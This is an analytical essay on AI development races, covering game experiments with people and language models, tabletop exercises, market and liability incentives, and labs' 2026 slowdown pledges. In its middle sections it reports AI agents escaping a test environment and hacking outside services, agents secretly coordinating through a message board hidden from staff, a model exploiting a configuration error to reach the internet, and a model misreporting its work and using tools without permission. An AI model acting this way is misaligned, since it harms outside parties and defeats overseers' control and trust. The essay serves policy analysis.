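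When the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time would lose everything about half the time. Taking that risk can be a sensible reply to a reckless rival. Suppose the rival chooses Unsafe at random in 56 per cent of rounds and the race lasts nine rounds. Always choosing Safe then earns about 7 points, and always choosing Unsafe about 12. Choosing Unsafe in six rounds earns about 37, because it usually wins and still leaves a 40 per cent chance of escaping the setback. Two players who both chose at random like this rival would earn about 29 points each, half of what they would earn if both always chose Safe. The participants' choices are therefore compatible with self-interest among people who don't expect restraint from each other, though real rivals respond to each other rather than choosing at random.

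### Does falling behind make people reckless?

According to the paper's title, it does, as the theory of the laggard's incentive would suggest. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people react to their rival's last move.

If a player is equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe when level with the rival after a round in which both chose Safe, the fitted model puts the player's chance of choosing Unsafe at about 65 per cent when the rival chose Unsafe instead. The chance is about 57 per cent when both chose Safe but the player is one step behind.

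The effect of position is barely statistically significant by the usual test, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. It also appears only after both players have chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. One reason may be that Unsafe choices move a player ahead, so reckless players tend to be in the lead. Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

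The reaction to the rival's last move also shrinks by more than half, and becomes only borderline statistically significant, when the analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both effects only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting either as causal.

They had also expected people who like risk to choose Unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble didn't predict behaviour in the race. If this carried over to real developers, replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one might have less effect than changing what the rival does. But how someone bets a few pence is weak evidence of how they would treat a risk to their life.

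### How far the game resembles an AI race

In several ways, the game should make restraint easier than it is for a real developer. Each company bears all of the danger it creates, knows the exact risk because the screen shows it in every round, and can protect itself by holding back, whatever its rival does. If people still race under these conditions, the claim that fear of loss alone deters developers looks doubtful.

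The low stakes, however, are a reason to expect founders to be more careful than the participants. Two companies that stay Safe throughout earn £1.18 each on average, compared with 14p for two that always race at the highest risk. A setback took away winnings from the race but not the £2 fee. People may gamble with a bonus for fun when they would never gamble with their lives, and the experiment doesn't measure how much more careful a founder would be.

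The experiment also had no group that played without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that they varied only the maximum risk, not the competition. Their data therefore can't show how many of the Unsafe choices came from competition and how many people would have made anyway for the extra points. A group facing a shared setback, in which either company's Unsafe choices could wipe out both companies, would come closer to the catastrophe in the theoretical models.

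### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues, two of whom ran the human experiment, had seven language models play the same game. Averaged over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average.

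For five of the models, Pham and colleagues give the rates over the whole race at each level of risk:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but still more than half the time when it reached 90 per cent. The OpenAI models hardly responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the developer in the self-interest argument, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Two companies that calculated their payoffs and trusted each other would do the same. Trust may have been easier here than between real rivals, because the same model played both companies.

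People varied much more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues grouped 760 human and AI players by the similarity of their moves in the first five rounds. People showed all eleven of the common patterns, while three mostly safe patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games. A simple program that guessed who had produced a sequence correctly identified 97 per cent of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's sequences but only 33 per cent of people's, which often looked like a model's.

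Players with similar averages can also play differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight in these predictions for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, the model whose average was closest to the human one.

### Prompts and comprehension

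The models' choices depended heavily on how the prompt described the company's executive. One test used six descriptions, from very cautious to very fond of risk. With the same rules and payoffs, moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A lab that used such a model to advise on its own race might therefore get advice that reflected the attitude to risk it had written into the prompt.

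It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, on 685 questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the position only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. The seven models may well be better at this, although most are small, cheap versions of their makers' products.

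Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four and five companies, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Theoretical models give different answers on whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, and these results don't settle the question, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt.

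When the prompt didn't describe its executive, GPT-5-nano's play fitted the idea that laggards take more risks, as it chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. With the bold descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because a company that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be leading, which may also explain the result for the human winners.

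### Tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises offer more realistic roles but lack controlled conditions and exact payoffs. In Intelligence Rising, a board game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019, players act as heads of government and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a typical game lasts four to five hours and has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

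The game's developers wrote in a 2024 paper that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". In the game, firms stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. In terms of the theoretical models, these players treat a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, which makes restraint very hard to sustain.

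"Generally" is a judgement by people who have run the game many times. We can't infer from it how often players held back, or how often they would have under different rules. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the race is very sensitive to who holds power in the United States. He added that players can still give safety priority when they count it as part of national security, so the race in these games isn't inevitable.

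The research organisation RAND has put people closer to government into similar situations. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of an exercise in which participants advise the US president. The participants first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks the government for support because it believes it has built AGI.

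Participants who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. How strongly people wanted to act also depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. This matches the theoretical models, in which players race harder when they see less danger or expect the winner's advantage to last longer. Predd and colleagues describe these as tendencies in the discussions and don't say how many participants took each side.

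*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same RAND series, drew on 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts across ten sessions. Its scenario was a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, so it provides no evidence about racing, but it shows that such exercises can include people who might advise on a real decision. They still don't include the founder whose company is at stake or the president who would have to choose, and participants lose nothing if the exercise ends badly.

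The designers also decide how dangerous the AI is. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an exercise with about a dozen people, run by the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to decide its values, which led it to put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. An exercise like this can show how people respond once a dangerous system exists, but real developers have to judge whether their system is dangerous, and they may get it wrong.

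## Whether the market rewards control

The participants in these experiments had no customers, but a real lab has to sell what it builds. LeCun and Aguirre agree that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worthless to its maker. If buyers also avoided systems that were only partly under control, a lab would start losing money long before a catastrophe, which would give it a commercial reason to keep control as its models grew stronger.

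### What buyers pay for

A business that lets an AI agent read its files and change its code needs the agent to follow instructions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune that year that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, a lab can pursue profit and safety with the same work. In 2026, Sacks made a similar claim about customers.

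Unhappy customers can also leave quickly. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the newspaper that the more immediate question for investors was whether misbehaving models would stop the company from growing.

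The best example in favour of the claim came in September 2026, when OpenAI halted the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth*, 2026). An agent that always finds a way round obstacles is more useful to customers than one that gives up easily, but it is also more likely to find a way out of a test environment.

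Spending on safety is another clue to how much control is worth to a lab. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety work were unclear, and that it had earlier said about 6 per cent of its AI research computing went to safety during a sample week in July. If customers paid a lot for control, the returns should be easier to see. But some of the work that keeps models obedient may count as ordinary product development, so the 6 per cent could understate the effort.

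### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents searching for the answers to a test broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and four other services. The breach involved an unreleased model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI earned $10 billion in the three months to September, so that cost equals about one to three hours of its earnings.

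The changes that followed were more expensive. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. It also estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

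OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 per cent in a quarter. If all of that growth came from new models, and the pause delayed all of it by two weeks, revenue would be roughly 6 per cent lower than without the pause, or about $600 million on quarterly sales of $10 billion. The pause probably cost less than that, because work on products for customers continued.

It is hard to say how much of the pause was a response to the market. OpenAI had also found that another model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its safety policy committed it to pausing development. The company released Astra within weeks of the pause. Around the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to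 slow the AI race*.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

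None of this seems to have driven customers away. OpenAI's revenue in the quarter of the incident was almost triple that of a year earlier, and the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its previous valuation was $852 billion. ChatGPT's paying users rose slightly to about 100 million, and operating losses grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

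These figures can't show how sales would have changed without the incident. OpenAI had launched a new family of models and a new agent for office work on 9 July, and its president, Greg Brockman, credited products like these for the recovery, as Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) reported. OpenAI had also cut its prices. Sales might have grown even faster without the incident.

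The incident was also a weaker test of customers' loyalty than it might seem, because the agents harmed outsiders and the model involved wasn't on sale. Customers whose own agents behaved well had little reason to cancel. Anxious customers also had no clear alternative, since Anthropic soon found that its models had breached real systems during testing too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

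Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any lab could damage the whole industry's reputation. If customers blame all the labs equally, a careful lab will win few customers from a careless one after an incident. All the labs would want to prevent incidents, but each would bear only part of the damage from its own.

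### When a slowdown pays

Some commentators thought the labs had a commercial reason to slow down anyway. After Amodei called for pacing in September and other lab leaders backed him, Semafor's technology editor suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable model might not be the best sales pitch (Albergotti, 2026).

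In *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that a slowdown would help the labs with several business problems, though he believed their concern about safety was sincere. He thought these problems, which he called "overhangs", came from how fast models were improving, so slower improvement would shrink them.

Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, argued in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that a lab preparing to sell shares could make more money from the models it already had, because training a new one costs billions of dollars and most business customers don't use the most advanced models. She also expected a slowdown to invite regulation that would hurt the cheaper Chinese and open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run). Critics who spoke to NPR for Allyn's (2026) *How an 'AI freeze'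 could make big AI companies bigger* similarly feared that a slowdown would entrench the largest labs.

The claim that self-interest restrains developers would be stronger if customers could absorb less progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, this would lower α, the growth in a firm's profits from its own progress. Firms in the example keep to the safe pace without any threat when the hazard is above a threshold, and cutting α from 2 to 1.5 lowers that threshold from 1.0 to 0.75. At the example's hazard of 0.9, racing would then no longer be stable.

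But Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, found no public evidence that money motivated the calls for a slowdown, although a coordinated one would ease the labs' finances. OpenAI's recovery also came largely from new products, which suggests that customers will still pay for improvements.

Labs' spending commitments also make it harder for them to pause. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. A pause in training would free some computing power to serve customers, but the company needs growing sales to pay for the rest of its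 commitments. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* also concludes that a slowdown would hurt American labs financially, though Chinese labs wouldn't necessarily gain what they lost.

A slowdown for profit would also be an unreliable safeguard. It would end once customers had caught up with the existing models or a rival had released a better one, regardless of how dangerous the next model was.

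### Profits that arrive before the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause a catastrophe, compare AI development to climbing a ladder. Each rung pays more than the last until one kills everybody, and nobody knows which. On this view, an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worthless, but the weaker systems built before it are profitable, so a lab pursuing profit can still end up building it.

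Suppose that each rung doubles a lab's value but has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal. Climbing one rung multiplies the lab's expected value by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a lab that cares only about expected value climbs. The same calculation applies at every rung. Ten rungs multiply its expected value by 357, but its chance of surviving all ten is only 35 per cent. As long as each rung doubled its value, the lab would keep climbing at any risk below 50 per cent a rung.

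A good track record can make the lab bolder. If it starts with no idea how dangerous a rung is and assumes that all rungs are equally dangerous, Laplace's rule of succession puts the danger of the next rung at 1 in *n* + 2 after *n* safe ones. That is 10 per cent after eight safe rungs and 5 per cent after 18. If the danger comes from an ability that none of the earlier models had, the lab's estimate falls while the real risk rises.

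Sales may be equally misleading about control. Customers can tell whether an agent did the task they gave it, but not how it would behave if it were much more capable or thought nobody was watching. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that models may be aware of its tests, which limits its ability to assess their safety. According to Forlini, OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the Hugging Face breach by leaving notes on a message board that its employees didn't know about. OpenAI's models were controlled well enough to satisfy paying customers during those months, despite a serious failure inside the company.

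The ladder image leaves out warnings, though. OpenAI survived a failure and responded with pauses and stricter monitoring. If smaller failures reliably come before the fatal one, a lab may learn to stop in time. But the lab would have to take each failure seriously enough, and the commercial damage in 2026 was too small to force it to.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that markets weed out careless companies. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, they argue that cutting corners is often a competitive strategy. They cite Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX's flight control system before two crashes killed 346 people. Both are still huge companies. The AI example they give is xAI, which won a contract from the US Department of Defense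 in July 2025 while the most advanced version of its chatbot was still calling itself Adolf Hitler.

These cases show that a company can survive serious misconduct, but not how often, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose companies that survived. The Volkswagen case fits their argument best. Drivers couldn't see the extra emissions, and other people breathed them, so customers had no reason to complain until regulators found out.

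### Losses larger than the company

Liability could make a developer account for harms that its customers ignore, but only up to the value of what it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by the legal economist Steven Shavell. Companies face this problem because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of doing $100 trillion in harm, which is about a year's output of the world economy. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But the firm can lose only the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. Other people bear the remaining 99 per cent of the expected harm.

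| Harm if things go wrong | Expected harm at a 1% risk | Firm's expected loss | Share the firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |

If $50 billion of safety work would remove the risk of the $100 trillion harm, it would be an excellent bargain for the world, but the firm would refuse to do it because it would save only $10 billion. The firm would also accept the risk for any project that raised its value by more than about $10.1 billion. A smaller rival worth $10 billion would expect to lose only $100 million from the same risk, so liability would deter it even less.

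Victims would recover less than the shareholders lost. Anthropic was worth between $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, depending on how the shares are counted. Most of that value comes from expected future profits, which a company that had just done $100 trillion of harm would be unlikely to earn. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover about 0.13 per cent of the harm.

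Limited liability protects the owners' other property, but not their lives. It therefore matters most for disasters that would cause more damage than the company is worth but that its owners expect to survive, such as an attack that wrecked many countries' infrastructure.

### How insurers, courts and investors priced the risk

Compulsory insurance is a common remedy for the judgment-proof problem, because firms pay for the risk through premiums before any harm occurs. For AI, the necessary cover may not exist. Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the example above, an insurer that covered all the harm would have to charge $1 trillion, the firm's entire value, just to break even.

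Courts can also act before harm occurs. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking to block the development of models that they allege the companies can't control. Such a court order would avoid the judgment-proof problem, because it wouldn't depend on what the companies could pay. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported that the groups rely partly on executives' own warnings, including Amodei's suggestion in 2025 of a 25 per cent chance of disastrous outcomes. If such statements hurt the companies in court, executives may become less willing to make them.

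Lenders charge AI companies extra interest. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) puts the premium on AI-linked debt at about 1.15 percentage points, compared with 0.78 for investment-grade debt in general. The largest data-centre companies had issued more than $350 billion of bonds in 2026, and paying the whole difference on that amount would cost them about $1.3 billion a year. But lenders worry about whether borrowers will repay, and the article links the higher rates to the cost of the building boom, not to loss of control.

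Investors seemed untroubled by the risks Anthropic disclosed. The company devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and then sold its shares at $83, above the announced range of $70 to $78. They closed 17 per cent higher on the first day, although the wider market fell more than 2 per cent, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Shareholders who became worried later could sell, but they couldn't outvote the seven co-founders, who control 50.1 per cent of the votes.

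The share price is weak evidence of how likely investors think a catastrophe is. A 10 per cent chance of a scandal that ruined only Anthropic should make its shares worth about 10 per cent less. A 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroyed everything would threaten every other investment equally, so investors could not protect themselves by selling Anthropic's shares and buying something else. They could therefore have paid the same $83 whether they expected human extinction or thought it impossible.

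## What the companies did after calling for a slowdown in 2026

Customers and investors gave the labs little reason to slow down in 2026, so any restraint had to come mostly from the companies themselves. That makes the year a useful test of the self-interest argument. By September the heads of several labs had publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. If fear of loss changes what developers do, their labs should have behaved differently afterwards.

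### The staff statement

Employees acted first, asking the US government on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). "Automated" development means that AI systems do a growing share of the research behind their successors. At the extreme, known as full recursive self-improvement, a model builds its successor with no human involvement.

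A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the first day has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison gave the number of signers as 1,324 and noted Pachocki's name near the top (Willison, 2026). The least worried developer can set the pace of a race, so the small number of signers at Meta may matter more than the large number at Anthropic, although the numbers also depend on how many people each company employs.

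The signers wanted governments to make a slowdown possible and did not ask their own employers to stop. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies' replies were friendly but made no commitments. Altman said the labs might have to pace development so that society could adapt, Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement", and Meta declined to comment, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Hassabis had recently proposed an international body to set standards for new models, and Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had endorsed the idea.

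### Amodei's three steps

In early September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Around the same time, demand for its new GPT-6 Astra model was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A lab that is short of computing power gives up less by training more slowly, because it can use the freed capacity to serve customers.

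On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, from which he concluded that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

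He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. He now considered the models a "gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning matches that of the lone builder, who should wait only while waiting makes the launch safer.

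Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

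Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reported that Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, however, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. As ChinaTalk points out, holding back finished models does not slow the growth of capabilities. It would reduce misuse by the public, but a lab could still lose control of a model it used only internally.

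Google supported a slowdown by planning to set up a standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic by early 2027, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### Why nobody stopped alone

Sacks replied "go ahead", which raises the question of why the labs didn't slow down on their own. No law obliged them to train at full speed, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both at the frontier. Sacks also argued that Amodei had no business running Anthropic if he really believed frontier AI could end humanity, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the labs to police themselves without a cartel or anyone's permission.

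Amodei argues that a lab that stops alone leaves the technology to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, valued the technology's benefits, and believed that people could build it safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals, so competition only partly explains why Anthropic keeps building powerful AI.

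Sacks has a better case on slowing down, which is a weaker demand than stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, a firm with a small lead loses very little by slowing first and watching whether its rival follows. Anthropic had a similar chance in September, after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and left Anthropic ahead with Claude Opus 5.5. Thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no stronger model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI shipped an upgrade or another lab caught up.

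Anthropic released two stronger models on 9 November. Google had begun releasing its Gemini 4 models in mid-October, so thezvi's exception for a rival catching up may already have applied. With three or more strong labs, one lab's restraint is not enough to make it worthwhile for another to hold back.

### The antitrust dispute

The labs could not easily solve this by signing a contract, because competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly can look like such a restriction. Felstead (2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

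Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the labs could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as AP reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

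Altman is right that a lab can improve its own safety, or slow its own training, without anyone's permission. The legal risk arises when rivals make their restraint depend on each other's, and in the models a safe pace lasts only if they do. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* don't need a contract, because each can watch what the other does and respond. But if a court accepted the subscribers' theory, a firm could run a legal risk just by announcing that it was willing to slow down, and such announcements help firms in a trust dilemma hold back.

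The dispute doesn't explain or excuse a lab's decision to release a particular model on a particular day, because the lab could have delayed the release without any rival's agreement.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

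- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets no limit on the pace of AI development and contains no penalties. The signers did not choose a common auditor or testing method, but they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The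 signers acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The Accord covers only part of one of Amodei's three steps, the one on evaluators, and does not specify how much access they should have. It also sets no speed limit, which matters more because labs in Gan's model speed up when audits improve. Meta joined, though few of its staff had supported the July statement, and Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step". Because even the least worried company was willing to sign, the Accord probably requires little that Meta wasn't already prepared to do.

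### What the evaluators could see

Anthropic and OpenAI then gave outside evaluators access. Anthropic began in October with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and OpenAI announced in November that it had agreements with METR and three other organisations.

On 5 November METR published its first detailed findings, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

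This exposes a difficulty in the idea that labs can keep each other to a safe pace through mutual monitoring. The details that would help a rival check how fast Anthropic is moving might also help it catch up. Evaluators can partly solve the problem by seeing the details and publishing only their verdict. The verdict on Anthropic was unwelcome, which suggests that the arrangement has some value. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi still thought that, because they had intellectual property to protect, both labs had fallen short of the employee-like access they had promised.

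Evaluators also have no power to slow development. They might help rivals learn of secret progress sooner, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model that helps only if the rivals would respond.

### What the labs released and what they held back

The labs went on releasing models after September, and they also held some back:

| Date in 2026 | Released | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) and GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI), on the same day | GPT-6.1 Astra, and 11 days of OpenAI's training |
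| Mid-October to 18 November | Four Gemini 4 models (Google) | |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos 5.2, except for vetted organisations |
| Mid-November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | |
| 30 November | | General release of Anthropic's newer frontier models, and the start of its next large training run |

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at the company, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," according to Freedom Bunker.

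OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was the clearest case of a lab giving up a product over alignment. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes used outside tools without permission. But Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, so it lost one release in a very fast cycle.

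The restraint Amodei announced on 30 November differed in that it affected training. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues and to move staff to security and monitoring.

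Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable but can still use it for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

OpenAI published its own essay on the same day. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes the essay's two proposals. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and the limits could be adjusted as confidence in safety grows. The second would require a lab to prove that its safeguards are adequate before it passes each new threshold of capability. The company thought that shared standards would stop cautious labs from losing out, and that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". The essay didn't mention a role for government, according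 to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026).

### How much slower

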